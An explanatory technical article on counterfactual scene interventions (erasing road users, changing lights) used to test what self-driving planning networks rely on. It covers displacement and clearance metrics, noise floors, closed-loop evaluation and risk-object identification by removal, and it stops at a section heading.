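# Counterfactual scene interventions: testing what driving networks rely on by changing the scene

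## What does it mean for a driving network to rely on something in the scene?

A counterfactual scene intervention tests what a self-driving system relies on. A researcher runs the system on a traffic scene, then changes only one thing in the scene, such as erasing a pedestrian or turning a red light green, and runs the system again on this counterfactual scene. If the system plans a different path, it relies on the thing that changed.

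Driving networks are learned models that turn sensor data or a list of detected objects into a driving decision or a planned path. Such a network can plan a good path for a bad reason. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that always plans short trajectories. It never comes near a pedestrian, so it can score as well as a network that yields to pedestrians. The two networks behave very differently when the scene changes.

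### From cameras to a planned path

Engineers traditionally built self-driving software as a chain of modules that detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), defines an end-to-end system as one in which training shapes the whole mapping from inputs to output around the final driving action or plan. These networks can still have plenty of internal structure, and many build a bird's-eye view of the road or keep one vector for each nearby car.

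For example, in the dataset that *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) presents, the network receives images from eight cameras around the car it drives (the ego vehicle), a route command (straight, left or right), and the ego vehicle's positions, velocities and accelerations over the past four seconds. It has to return the ego vehicle's positions over the next five seconds, which are called the planned trajectory. Because the route command carries no information about speed, a decision to stop can come only from the images or the ego vehicle's recent motion.

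Most driving networks learn by imitation. The car records a person driving, and each moment of the recording becomes a training example that pairs the sensor data with where the driver went next. The examples don't include the driver's reasons. Training adjusts the network until its planned trajectory is close to the driver's. Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of this method.

Researchers then test the network in one of two settings. In open loop, the network plans on recorded data, and its plan has no effect on what it receives next. The usual score is the average distance between the planned trajectory and the human driver's. In closed loop, the network's actions move the car in a simulator, so a small error changes the next camera images, and errors can build up.

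Open-loop and closed-loop results often disagree. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results and found a rank correlation of only −0.36 between distance error and closed-loop driving score, which is indistinguishable from zero with seven networks. The score from NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that checks each plan for collisions, road departures and progress, correlated much more strongly with closed-loop score, at 0.90 over eight networks.

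*AutoE2E* (2026) describes a network that was trained and scored in open loop and then failed in closed loop. When its developers let it drive in five simulated scenes, it hit nothing, but it left the road in four of them within about four seconds of taking over. They then replayed the scenes with one input, the recent history of the car's turning rate, set to zero. The plan now stayed within about 2° of straight, even at moments when the live run had already drifted 5° to 10° off the lane. This showed that the network had been copying its own recent turns. Every test of this kind uses the same basic method of changing one input and running the network again.

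### One stop, several possible reasons

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a junction. The light is red, another car is stopped at the line in the same lane, and the network plans to stop behind it. The human driver in the recording did the same, so the plan counts as accurate. The network may have responded to the light or to the lead car. It may also have responded to neither and simply continued the ego vehicle's existing deceleration, since a car that has been slowing for two seconds usually keeps slowing.

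A tester can distinguish these possibilities by editing the scene. The table gives the outcome when the tester removes the light (or turns it green), removes the lead car, does both or does neither.

| What makes the network stop | Neither removed | Light removed | Lead car removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The red light only | stops | drives on | stops | drives on |
| The lead car only | stops | stops | drives on | drives on |
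| Either one | stops | stops | stops | drives on |
| Only the two together | stops | drives on | drives on | drives on |
| Something else, such as its own slowing | stops | stops | stops | stops |

All five networks behave the same way in the recorded scene. Any two of them behave differently in at least one of the four scenes, so running a network once in each scene identifies the rule it follows. This assumes that an extra reason to stop never makes a network drive on.

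A careful driver stops for either the red light or the stationary car ahead. If we remove the light, staying stopped is still correct because the car blocks the lane, and a network that responds only to the light would hit the car. If we remove the car instead, a network that responds only to the car would drive into the junction on red.

If the plan doesn't change after one edit, that is only weak evidence that the network ignores what was edited. A network that stops for either the light or the car will keep the same plan when the tester removes just one of them, and so will a network that ignores both. The tester has to remove both to tell these networks apart.

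Reliance comes in degrees, because a change to the scene may only make the network stop three metres further along or brake half a second later. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan's reliance on an object as the size of the change in the plan when that object is removed from the network's internal list. This definition doesn't address whether the reliance is good. A network should rely on a lead car but not on a building beside the road, and distinguishing the two cases takes some outside knowledge of driving.

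*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an early experiment close to the "lead car removed" column. Cloned networks drove through a simulated town with no other traffic, so they had no car ahead to copy. The best model crossed 47% of lights on red, and a version with 100 hours of training data crossed 27%. The paper concludes that the networks did stop for many red lights. They had therefore learned something about the light itself, but they were still unsafe.

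### Why accuracy on recorded drives cannot separate them

Red lights and stopped cars appear together in recordings of busy junctions. The drives researchers hold back for testing come from the same kind of recording, so the two cues appear together there too, and a network that relies on the wrong one has little or no drop in its test score.

A large dataset contains some natural exceptions, such as scenes where the ego vehicle reaches the red light first. A network that responds only to lead cars would fail there, but the usual score averages these scenes with thousands of others, so the failures barely affect it unless someone scores them separately. A network that merely continues the car's existing slowdown is even harder to detect, because in open-loop evaluation the ego motion in the input comes from the human driver. If the driver has begun to brake for the light, the input already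 includes the braking, and the network can extend it without using the images.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) showed that a planner given only the car's own motion, with no camera input, could match the best open-loop results of the time on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), setting the speed input of a planner called VAD to zero raised its distance error by more than 800%.

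Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found the same imbalance in Alpamayo-1.5, a recent vision-language-action model. Such a model takes in images, can write text about them and outputs a driving plan. They removed one input at a time on 120 recorded clips. Removing the history of the car's own motion shifted the planned forward movement roughly ten times as far as blanking out the cameras. For sideways movement, the cameras had much more influence.

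Ego motion is still a legitimate input, and its effect depends on how the network is trained. *DriveMLP* (2026) compares planners with and without it on a simulated driving benchmark. Adding the car's own state lowered the score of a transformer trained by imitation from 61.25 to 54.76 points, but raised the score of a planner trained by trial and error in closed loop from 78.79 to 90.38. A plausible explanation is that closed-loop training exposes a network to the results of its own braking, so it gains less from copying that braking.

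Researchers call the general problem causal confusion, after *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). The paper describes a hypothetical network that learns to brake whenever the brake indicator on the dashboard lights up. It also cites an experiment in a realistic video game, in which a network given the car's past positions predicted held-out human driving better than one without them (an error of 0.834 against 0.989) but had about twice as many collisions when it drove.

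Scores broader than distance can also miss changes in what a network relies on. *DriveZero* (2026) added a red-light objective to a network's training. Red-light violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but the benchmark does not count them, and all six of the network's overall scores went down. Guo and colleagues changed what a planner relied on by suppressing its response to road users that could not physically affect it, yet the standard open-loop measures moved by less than 0.1 m.

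### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl explained in general terms why observation is not enough here. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels.

The lowest level is association, which describes how often things occur together, such as how often the network stops in scenes that contain a red light. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where one observes x. It can be estimated from recorded drives, but the estimate mixes the light's influence with that of everything that tends to accompany red lights. *DriveFoundry* (2026) includes a training example of the same problem with another driver's behavior, in which an SUV beside the ego vehicle suddenly stops near a crosswalk. The SUV may be responding to an approaching pedestrian,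 the red signal or a queue, and one cannot tell which from the stop alone.

Intervention, the level of doing, concerns how often the network would stop if someone set the light to green, whatever colour it would otherwise have had. This probability is written P(y | do(x)), where "do" marks a value that an experimenter imposes. Because the experimenter picks the colour, it is no longer correlated with stopped cars or with a driver who is already braking.

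The top level, the counterfactual, concerns a single case that has already happened. If the network stopped at a red light, would it have stopped in that same scene had the light been green? An average over many scenes cannot answer this question, because the network may rely on the light at one junction and on the lead car at the next.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that data from one level of Pearl's hierarchy almost always leaves questions at the higher levels open, so more recorded driving of the same kind does not help. But they also point out that someone who has the mechanism itself can compute the answers directly.

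### Two questions that are easy to confuse

A driving network is such a mechanism, and anyone who has its weights and the recorded input can run it again. Pearl's example of a counterfactual that no experiment can test is a patient who has taken a drug, because the same patient can't go back and not take it. With a network, the tester can change the light, keep the rest of the input the same and record the new plan. Some planners draw random numbers as they generate a trajectory, so the tester also has to keep those numbers the same, as Yang and colleagues did for one of theirs. The result is exactly what the network would have output on the changed input.

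To test whether a driving network relies on a traffic light, we change the light to green and rerun the network with the lead car still in place and the ego vehicle still slowing, even though the scene may look odd. The rerun doesn't show what would have happened at the junction if the light had been green. The lead car would probably have driven off, the ego vehicle might never have slowed down, and the car behind it might have followed more closely.

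A recording can't show what would have happened in the world if the scene had been different, because each drive happens only once. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, study a version of the question in which the ego vehicle acts differently. In one of their examples, a red car emerges from a side street in the recording, and they ask what the camera would have recorded if the ego vehicle had accelerated. A correct answer has to include the red car. A video model that receives only the moments before the car appeared, plus the new action, can produce a plausible future without it. To answer correctly, the model has to infer the state of that particular world from the whole recording, and this inference can be wrong.

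Closed-loop tests involve both questions at once. The network computes its own plan at each step, but a simulator or some other model supplies everything the network meets afterwards. Testers can therefore record that the network would have planned to stop, but any claim that the crash would not have happened is always partly a claim about the model of the world.

### Where a tester can intervene

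The simplest place to change a scene is the object list, a table of road users and map features that some networks take in instead of images. A tester can delete the lead car's entry or switch the traffic light's state in the map. *DriveZero* uses this kind of input, and each piece of road in it has a traffic-light label of red, yellow, green or unknown. These edits are exact and take almost no effort. They can also show that a network ignores information it has. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tested whether a network used the stop-line feature in its input. Yielding behaviour changed in only one scenario, so the test gave no evidence that the network used the feature.

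To test a network that drives from camera images, a tester has to change the images. One way is to cut the lead car out of a frame and fill the gap with plausible road. The rest of the photograph stays real, but the network may react to traces of the editing, and a single edited frame supports only an open-loop test. A simulator can render the same street with and without the car, which avoids retouching, but the street is artificial.

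A 3D reconstruction of a recorded drive lies between the two. Cercola and colleagues took a vehicle from such a reconstruction, placed it 40 m ahead in the ego lane and let the network replan repeatedly as it approached. A generative video model can go further and produce scenes that no camera recorded, but it may also change things the tester meant to hold fixed.

The remaining option is to change the network's internal features instead of its input. Many networks turn camera images into one vector per detected object before planning. Guo and colleagues replace an object's vector with a neutral one and then run the planner, which requires no image editing. But other vectors may also contain information about the lead car, and the neutral vector may not match anything a real empty lane would produce.

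## How is the effect of a scene change measured?

The effect of a scene change is the difference between the trajectories the network plans for the original and changed scenes. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving down a straight lane at 8 m/s (about 29 km/h), and a pedestrian is standing in the lane 24 m ahead. With the pedestrian in view, the network plans to brake steadily at 2 m/s² and stop after 16 m. When a tester erases the pedestrian, the network plans to continue at 8 m/s.

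| Time from now | Planned position, pedestrian present | Planned position, pedestrian erased | Distance between the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 7 m | 8 m | 1 m |
| 2 s | 12 m | 16 m | 4 m |
| 3 s | 15 m | 24 m | 9 m |
| 4 s | 16 m | 32 m | 16 m |

### The distance between two plans

The average of the last column is the plan displacement, here 7.5 m. As a formula it is

D(X, Y) = (1/T) Σ ‖X_t − Y_t‖

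where X_t and Y_t are the positions that the two plans give for time t, and T is the number of times compared. The final displacement uses only the last pair of positions and comes to 16 m.

The average and final displacement error (ADE and FDE) come from trajectory forecasting, where they compare a prediction with the path a person drove. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) instead uses them to compare two plans from the same model. A large value then means that the plan changed a lot, but the change may be for better or worse.

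In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) erased objects one at a time from camera images and ran Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model, on each version. Among the 360 objects whose removal moved the plan most, how far the plan moved had almost no correlation (+0.03) with the change in the model's error relative to the human driver's path.

Displacements also depend on how far ahead the plans reach. Over the first two seconds of the example, the plan displacement is 2.5 m, a third of its four-second value. Yang and colleagues compare plans over 2.5 s because all six of their models plan at least that far. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, use 5 s, the horizon of the open-source driving system Autoware. In one of their scenes, a car approaching a junction from the left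 makes Autoware slow down from 50 km/h, which gives a displacement of 6.1 m. The same braking would give a much smaller displacement over 2.5 s, so results from different studies are comparable only if they use the same horizon.

### Speed, path and decisions

Plan displacement combines changes in speed with changes in path. Both plans in the example run straight down the lane, so the whole 7.5 m comes from the difference in speed. If we compare the shapes of the two paths and ignore timing, the difference is zero.

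The spacing of the positions gives the planned speed. During the fourth second, the car would average 1 m/s with the pedestrian present and 8 m/s without, a change of 7 m/s. During the first second, the change is only 1 m/s. A tester who reports a change in planned speed therefore has to state which part of the plan it covers.

The effect of a scene change can be measured by whether it flips a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the car will stop. If "stop" means that the planned speed reaches zero within four seconds, erasing the pedestrian flips the decision from stop to drive on. A flip is easy to interpret, but it depends on the cutoff and ignores the size of the change. A network that slowed the car to 0.3 m/s for the pedestrian would count as driving on with or without the pedestrian, even though it responded strongly.

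### Why size without direction misleads

A second network with the two plans swapped would brake to a stop on the empty road and drive on at 8 m/s when the pedestrian is there. By these measures, it would respond to pedestrians as much as the first network does. Its plan displacement would still be 7.5 m and its final displacement would still be 16 m, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

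To tell them apart, one has to measure where the plan moves relative to the pedestrian. Yang and colleagues define the clearance at time t as

c_t = ‖X_t − P_t‖ − 1.0 m − 0.4 m

where P_t is the pedestrian's recorded position, 1.0 m is half the width of the car and 0.4 m is the radius of a standing adult. In the example, the closest approach with the pedestrian in view is 8 − 1.4 = 6.6 m. The other plan runs over the spot where the pedestrian stands, so its closest approach is −1.4 m. Seeing the pedestrian therefore changes the clearance by +8 m for the first network and by −8 m for the swapped one. This is more than a theoretical worry, since Yang and colleagues found released models whose plans often moved towards the pedestrian.

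They also average the clearance over the whole plan, capping each value at 10 m so that scenes with a distant pedestrian don't dominate. At the four times in the table, this average is 8.55 m with the pedestrian in view and 5.45 m without, a change of only +3.1 m. This is smaller than the change in closest approach, partly because in the plan made without the pedestrian in view, the car regains clearance as it drives away from the person it has just hit. The closest approach is therefore safer to rely on when the two measures disagree.

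Greater clearance doesn't always mean a safer plan. A car can gain distance from someone who is crossing by accelerating past in front of them, so it helps to look at the planned speed as well. Speed isn't enough on its own either, because the same braking can be safe or dangerous depending on where the person is. The recorded pedestrian also keeps walking the same way whatever the car plans, whereas in reality they might stop or jump back.

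### How far the plan moves when nothing has changed

A displacement of half a metre is weak evidence that a scene change had an effect if the network's plan shifts by that much between runs of the same scene. With Autoware, the effect is easy to separate from this variation. In another scene from Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, a car stops to give way at the junction, and Autoware's plans with and without that car are identical. The researchers can therefore count an object as relevant whenever the displacement is above 0 m.

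A planner that draws random numbers can produce different trajectories for the same scene, so a threshold of zero would make everything relevant. Panda and colleagues therefore draw many trajectories for both the original and the changed scene, average each set and measure the distance between the two averages. Forecasting studies usually keep only the sample closest to the true path, but a similar rule could hide a real effect here, because with enough samples one may land near the original plan by chance.

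Averaging reduces the noise. If single samples have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of K independent samples has a standard deviation of σ√(2/K). For σ = 2 m, two single plans for the same scene typically differ by about 2.8 m, while two averages of 16 plans each differ by about 0.7 m.

Averaging plans can also hide the effect of a scene change. Suppose all plans go straight on an empty road, but with an obstacle ahead, half pass 2 m to its left and half 2 m to its right. The average plan still goes straight, so its displacement is zero. *DRIFT* (2026) warns of a version of this problem in a planner that generates 48 candidate paths, where a plain average may blend distinct manoeuvres. A tester can guard against this by also checking the spread of the samples or counting how many pass on each side.

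Using the same random seed for both scenes removes much of the noise. Manalu and colleagues compare each changed run with a baseline run from the same scene and seed, and repeat the comparison for three seeds. A single seed would show the effect for only one draw of the noise. Fixed seeds may work less well for models that write text before they plan, because if the edit changes the length of the text, the random numbers used afterwards may no longer match between the two runs.

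In tests on Alpamayo 1, Panda and colleagues used each of three seeds to rank the 6 to 32 objects in a scene by how far removing each object moved the plan. Only 39.7% of the objects in the top three stayed there across seeds, and only 5.7% of all objects kept their exact rank. They conclude that averages over a class of objects, such as buses or traffic lights, are reliable but that the scores of single objects are not.

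A stable benchmark score does not rule out this problem. *DRIFT*'s score on NAVSIM ranged only from 89.48 to 89.64 over ten seeds, but that score is an average over the whole test set, and shifts in individual plans can cancel out or incur no penalty. Scene interventions therefore require measuring the noise for each scene.

### Dividing by the noise floor

The noise floor is how far a plan moves when nothing that matters has changed. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, measured it for PlanT 2.0, a planner that works from a list of objects. PlanT attaches a marker for list position to each object, so the same cars in a different order can produce a different plan. This matters for removal tests in particular, because deleting one entry can move all the later ones up a place.

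They compared PlanT's plans for the same objects in different orders and took the 99th percentile of the resulting changes as the floor, which gave 2.0 m/s for planned speed and 1.5 m for the planned path. They then defined the relevance of an object as

R = max(speed change / 2.0 m/s, path change / 1.5 m)

where both changes come from removing that object. An object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1. Taking the larger ratio means that a slow car ahead is relevant whether PlanT brakes behind it or changes lane to overtake.

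These floors are high. PlanT steers along a path of 20 points spaced 1 m apart, and the path change is the average distance between matching points. If PlanT shifts its path by a metre to give a cyclist room, the change stays under 1.5 m, so the cyclist would count as irrelevant. The formula takes the larger of the two parts rather than their sum, so an object that changes the speed by 1.9 m/s and the path by 1.4 m also falls short, with an R of 0.95.

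The pedestrian in the worked example would be missed too. PlanT sets its speed from its third and fourth predicted positions, which lie 0.75 s and 1 s ahead. A car braking at 2 m/s² from 8 m/s averages 6.25 m/s between those times, so the speed change is 1.75 m/s and R = 1.75 / 2.0 = 0.875. The pedestrian therefore counts as irrelevant, even though the network has planned a full stop for them. Braking would have to exceed about 2.3 m/s² to pass the threshold in that frame.

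A strict floor limits false alarms, though. A scene may contain 20 objects, and the tester removes each of them in turn. If each removal disturbs the plan as much as a reordering does, a floor at the 90th percentile would produce about two false alarms per scene for speed alone, while a floor at the 99th percentile would produce about one false alarm per five scenes. However, with such a strict floor, an R below 1 can't distinguish an object with no effect from one with a moderate effect, which matters when researchers use R as the reference for judging attention maps.

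A tester could lower the floor without accepting more false alarms by shuffling the object list many times within one scene, with and without the object, and comparing the two averages. The floor is set so that 99 of 100 reorderings change the plan by less than that amount, so the noise in most scenes is probably well below it. Averaging requires more runs, but a planner that reads object lists needs little compute.

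Measuring the floor also showed that about one reordering in a hundred changed PlanT's planned speed by more than 2.0 m/s (7 km/h), even though the road and everything on it stayed the same.

### Nuisance edits and blank cameras

Rerunning an unchanged scene does not show how the network reacts to edits in general. Testers therefore also make a nuisance edit, a change that should not alter correct driving. Yang and colleagues darken and tint the image so that it looks like night, and compare two displacements:

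F = D(original plan, plan with the pedestrian erased)

I = D(original plan, plan for the night-style image)

A network that uses the pedestrian and ignores the lighting has an F far larger than its I. Suppose the night-style image moves the plan in the worked example to 7.5, 13, 16.5 and 18 m. The differences are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 m, so I is 1.25 m, and F, at 7.5 m, is six times as large. With an I of 10 m and the same F, the network would be responding more to the lighting, which should make no difference, than to the pedestrian.

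The result depends on the choice of nuisance edit. A night-style filter is a demanding comparison because it changes every pixel, while erasing a pedestrian changes only a small patch. Some careful drivers also slow down in the dark. If F is smaller than I, the network's response to the pedestrian is therefore smaller than its response to lighting, but it may still take pedestrians into account. Erasing something harmless with the same tool is a closer comparison because it leaves similar traces of editing.

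The same logic works for other inputs and outputs. *SparseWAM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed lead vehicles and inserted pedestrians, changed the weather and lighting for comparison, and measured how far the network's internal description of the scene shifted. It shifted strongly after the edits that change driving decisions and much less after the others. Manalu and colleagues edit a model's written reasoning, and their nuisance edit is a paraphrase that keeps the original meaning. They subtract the paraphrase's effect scene by scene to isolate the part of the response that comes from the meaning. They also feed the model's own unedited text back in by the same route to check that the editing procedure works as intended.

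A tester can blank the cameras completely to measure how much the plan depends on vision, then express the effect of a smaller edit as a share of the effect of blanking. On the same set of recorded drives, blanking moved the plan of Alpamayo-1.5 by 3.28 m on average and that of AutoVLA, another vision-language-action model, by 2.58 m. An edit that moves the plan by 0.5 m therefore has 15% of the effect of blanking for Alpamayo-1.5 and 19% for AutoVLA.

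The response to blanking the images is a useful reference, but other scene changes can produce a larger one. Without images, a network may continue at its current speed. On an empty road that is already the plan, so blanking barely changes it, while inserting a pedestrian could move it by 7.5 m, far more than 100% of the blanking response. Black images are also unlike ordinary driving data, and the network may react to them oddly. If a model relies mostly on the car's recent motion, its blanking response is small, so even a scene change that produces a large percentage of that response can have little effect on the plan.

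### What a single plan leaves out

All the measures so far can be taken in open loop, from a single moment of a recording. If the human driver has already stopped for the pedestrian at that moment, the network can plan to stay stopped in both versions of the scene. The displacement between the two plans is then zero, whether or not the network detected the pedestrian.

A driving network also makes a new plan many times a second, so the car carries out only the beginning of each one. The final displacement of 16 m in the example describes a place the car may never try to reach. A single frame also can't show that a network doesn't respond to a pedestrian at 24 m but brakes hard at 12 m, or that it plans to stop in one frame and drops the plan in the next.

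Newer open-loop benchmarks close only part of this gap. The second version of NAVSIM adds views rendered in advance from positions near the human driver's path, but as *LaWanle* (2026) points out, the model still never sees a view that its own plan produced. Wang and colleagues note that NAVSIM also replays other road users as recorded, whatever the car does, while a closed-loop benchmark such as Bench2Drive lets them react.

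In closed loop, the tester can count collisions. For example, the tester can hide a pedestrian from the network's input but leave the pedestrian standing in the simulated street. If the car hits the pedestrian in 1 of 20 runs when the network receives the full scene and in 19 of 20 when the pedestrian is hidden, the network's use of the pedestrian input lowers the collision rate by 90 percentage points.

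Overall driving scores are less reliable for measuring the effect of a scene change. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) parked two cars to block a road in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA's score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other offences. SimLingo, a vision-language driving model, hit the blockage in all 12 runs but averaged a higher score (52.2) than the three agents that always stopped (37.8 to 40.6). Bulat and colleagues therefore record separately whether the car tries to pass and whether it gets through without contact.

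Even a count of collisions leaves out near misses. In a narrow corridor in the same study, three agents made 42 passes without contact, but 15 of those passes cleared a barrier by less than 13 cm, the room allowed for a wing mirror. Reporting the smallest clearance alongside the collision rate would show these near misses.

### Why closed-loop runs drift apart

A closed-loop comparison isolates the network's response to the edit only until the car first acts differently. In the worked example, after one second the braking car is at 7 m and moving at 6 m/s, while the other is at 8 m and still moving at 8 m/s. Their next camera images differ both because of the pedestrian and because the cars are in different places. The network also receives a different speed, and if it tends to continue its own recent motion, it may keep braking because it was already braking. Other traffic then reacts differently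 to the two cars. A difference in the plans ten seconds later is still caused by the edit, but it no longer shows that the network is responding to the pedestrian at that moment.

Comparing the two plans at the last step before the actions diverge measures the direct response. Measuring the total effect on the drive requires outcomes from many runs, because a single pair of runs may differ by chance. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that CARLA gives different results for repeated tests with the same starting conditions. When Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times with the same traffic seed, they got two outcomes, with scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics simulation diverged. Bulat and colleagues therefore treat every run as one random draw, pool runs over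 several seeds and report an interval.

The network can also be a source of randomness. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) describes tests of a vision-language-action model in a deterministic simulator. Three runs from the same seed still gave inconsistent outcomes for 39% to 60% of seeds, depending on the task. When the researchers also fixed the model's sampling noise, three repeats agreed on all 100 seeds they tried.

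Unchanged reruns can serve as a placebo when measuring the effect of a scene edit. If 50% of failed runs succeed after an edit, but 40% succeed when the same scene is rerun unchanged, the edit accounts for only 10 percentage points.

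## Which road user made the driver stop?

A removal test can also help explain why a human driver stopped. Researchers can't repeat the human drive without the pedestrian, but they can train a network to predict what the driver does and rerun it with the pedestrian removed. Li, Chan and Chen (2020) took this approach in *Who Make Drivers Stop?* for a task they called risk object identification. They defined a risk object as one that influences the driver's behaviour, whether or not a collision is likely.

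### Removing one road user at a time

The method starts from about one second of video from a forward-facing camera, in which the driver stops, yields or swerves around something. Li and colleagues group all three responses under "stop" and call everything else "go". The program then works through these steps:

1. A detector finds the vehicles and pedestrians in each frame, and a tracker links the detections of each object into a track.
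2. The program masks one object in every frame and deletes its track.
3. The network predicts "go" or "stop" from what remains and gives each answer a confidence score.
4. The program restores the object and repeats the test with the next one.
5. It picks the object whose removal gives the highest score for "go".

Suppose a clip shows a crossing pedestrian, a parked van and an oncoming car, and the network gives "go" a score of 0.10. The score rises to 0.85 without the pedestrian, but only to 0.15 without the van and 0.12 without the car, so the program identifies the pedestrian as the reason for stopping.

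The program has to delete the pedestrian's track as well as mask the pixels, because the network computes one vector for the whole image and one for each tracked object. It averages the object vectors and joins the result to the image vector, so if the program only masked the pixels, the average would still include the pedestrian. The masking uses partial convolutions, which are image-processing layers that skip the masked pixels and work from the visible ones around them, because an ordinary layer would process a blacked-out rectangle as part of the street.

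### Training on the driver's response alone

Each training clip needs only the label "go" or "stop". Nobody has to mark the road user that caused the stop, because the network can learn from the differences between clips. Clips with someone crossing the street tend to be labeled "stop", and clips of similar streets with no one crossing tend to be labeled "go". The removal test then identifies which object led the network to predict "stop". The dataset had boxes around the risk objects in only a tiny portion of its frames, and Li and colleagues used them for evaluation.

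To make the network tolerate masks, they masked one random object in each "go" clip that had more than one, and kept the label. A driver who drove on with a pedestrian on the pavement would presumably have done the same without that pedestrian. In a "stop" clip, a random mask might cover whatever made the driver stop. Even if the cause were known, the right label after removing it would be unclear, since a driver waiting behind a car at a red light would still wait if the car were gone.

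The network therefore never trains on a "stop" scene with the cause of the stop removed, which is the case that matters most in the test. It has to extrapolate from other clips. Every masked training clip is also labeled "go", so the network could learn to treat a mask as a sign of "go".

### Scores on recorded drives

Li and colleagues tested the method on the Honda Research Institute Driving Dataset, which contains 104 hours of ordinary driving. They used 311 frames with crossing vehicles, 84 with crossing pedestrians, 136 with parked vehicles and 99 with congestion. They left out stops for red lights and stop signs because the method assumes that the cause is a vehicle or a pedestrian.

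*DROID* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2021) extended the method to almost seven seconds of video. Its network also predicts the driver's intended manoeuvre and models how the ego vehicle interacts with other road users, lane markings and traffic lights.

The table gives the percentage of frames in which each method picked the labelled object, averaged over ten thresholds for how closely the two boxes must overlap.

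| Method | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random object | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Object with most predicted driver gaze | 16.8 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 21.3 |
| Object with most network attention | 36.5 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Pixel attention, then masking | 41.9 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 62.7 |
| Removal, 2020 | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |
| Removal, *DROID* | 32.5 | 12.9 | 28.4 | 57.5 |

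The 2020 method did best in all four scenarios, largely because it masked random objects during training. Without masking, its score for parked vehicles was 24.7. *DROID*'s single network had to handle all four scenarios, while Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each, so the newer network's lower scores don't mean that it was worse.

*DROID* also compares removal with attention inside the same network. Removal was better for crossing vehicles (32.5 against 25.0) but made almost no difference in congestion (57.5 against 57.4), where the driver usually stops for the car straight ahead. Each removal took about 0.15 seconds, so a scene with more than ten objects needed over 1.5 seconds. That is too slow for a warning system.

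### The driver's reason, the network's reliance and the danger

Suppose a driver stops at a red light behind another car and doesn't notice a cyclist approaching from the side. The driver stops because of the light, but a network trained to predict this driver may rely on the car ahead, and the cyclist may be the greatest danger. If a removal test then identifies the car, it correctly shows what the network relies on, but not why the driver stopped or which road user posed the greatest danger.

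The test reveals the driver's reason only if the network reacts to a removal as the driver would have. Good predictions on recorded clips can't establish this. In *DROID*, masking random objects during training raised the average accuracy over the go and stop classes from 79% to 88%, but the score for finding the right pedestrian fell from 13.2 to 12.9. *DROID* suggests that the network is biased towards vehicles because the detector found about 17 vehicles for every pedestrian.

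The algorithm also selects an object every time. If the scores for "go" after removing each of three objects in turn are 0.12, 0.11 and 0.13, it selects the third, even though the network still predicts "stop" without it. A driver who stops for a red light on a street with parked cars would be recorded as stopping for one of the cars. The algorithm could instead select an object only if removing it changes the prediction to "go", and otherwise report that no single object explains the stop. This would miss cases in which two road users each give enough reason to stop.

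Masks can disturb neighbouring objects too. When a group of pedestrians was crossing, the 2020 network gave each one a high risk score, although the driver would have stopped for the rest of the group anyway. The scores fell when Li and colleagues painted in the background by hand instead of using a mask.

### How researchers label the driver's reason

In the Honda dataset, annotators rather than the drivers themselves explained each stop. They first gave it a type of cause, such as a crossing vehicle. Two people then marked the closest object of that type, and a third checked whether they agreed. These labels favour any method that tends to pick nearby objects, but neither the 2020 paper nor *DROID* reports a comparison with choosing the nearest object.

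Other datasets label causes more broadly. *CausalAgents* (2022) asked people to mark every road user whose presence would influence a human driver. Its instructions call causality "an inherently subjective label" and tell labellers to include doubtful cases. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) objects that people overlook indirect effects. For example, a labeller may miss a car two places ahead that makes the car in between brake.

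In *Towards Driver Behavior Understanding*, Agarwal, Chen and Dariush (2026) asked experienced drivers to watch 4,691 clips, imagine themselves at the wheel and mark what made the car stop or swerve. The annotators agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.87, but they could still have agreed on a plausible reason that wasn't the driver's.

Agarwal and colleagues still used removal to identify the road user responsible, but with a new network. On the Honda frames, it averaged 40.4 over the four scenarios, against 32.8 for *DROID*. On their own, more varied clips, the best version reached only 22.1, against 7.0 for a random choice. The same version recognised that the driver had stopped or swerved with an average precision of 96%, so it often detected the driver's reaction without identifying the cause.

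Traffic lights were the hardest case, with a score of 0.9 against 2.9 for a random choice. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable detection and tracking, and to the difficulty of reasoning about objects outside the car's path. If the detector misses a light, a removal test can't identify it as the cause of the stop and will select a road user instead.

### Testing against known dangers

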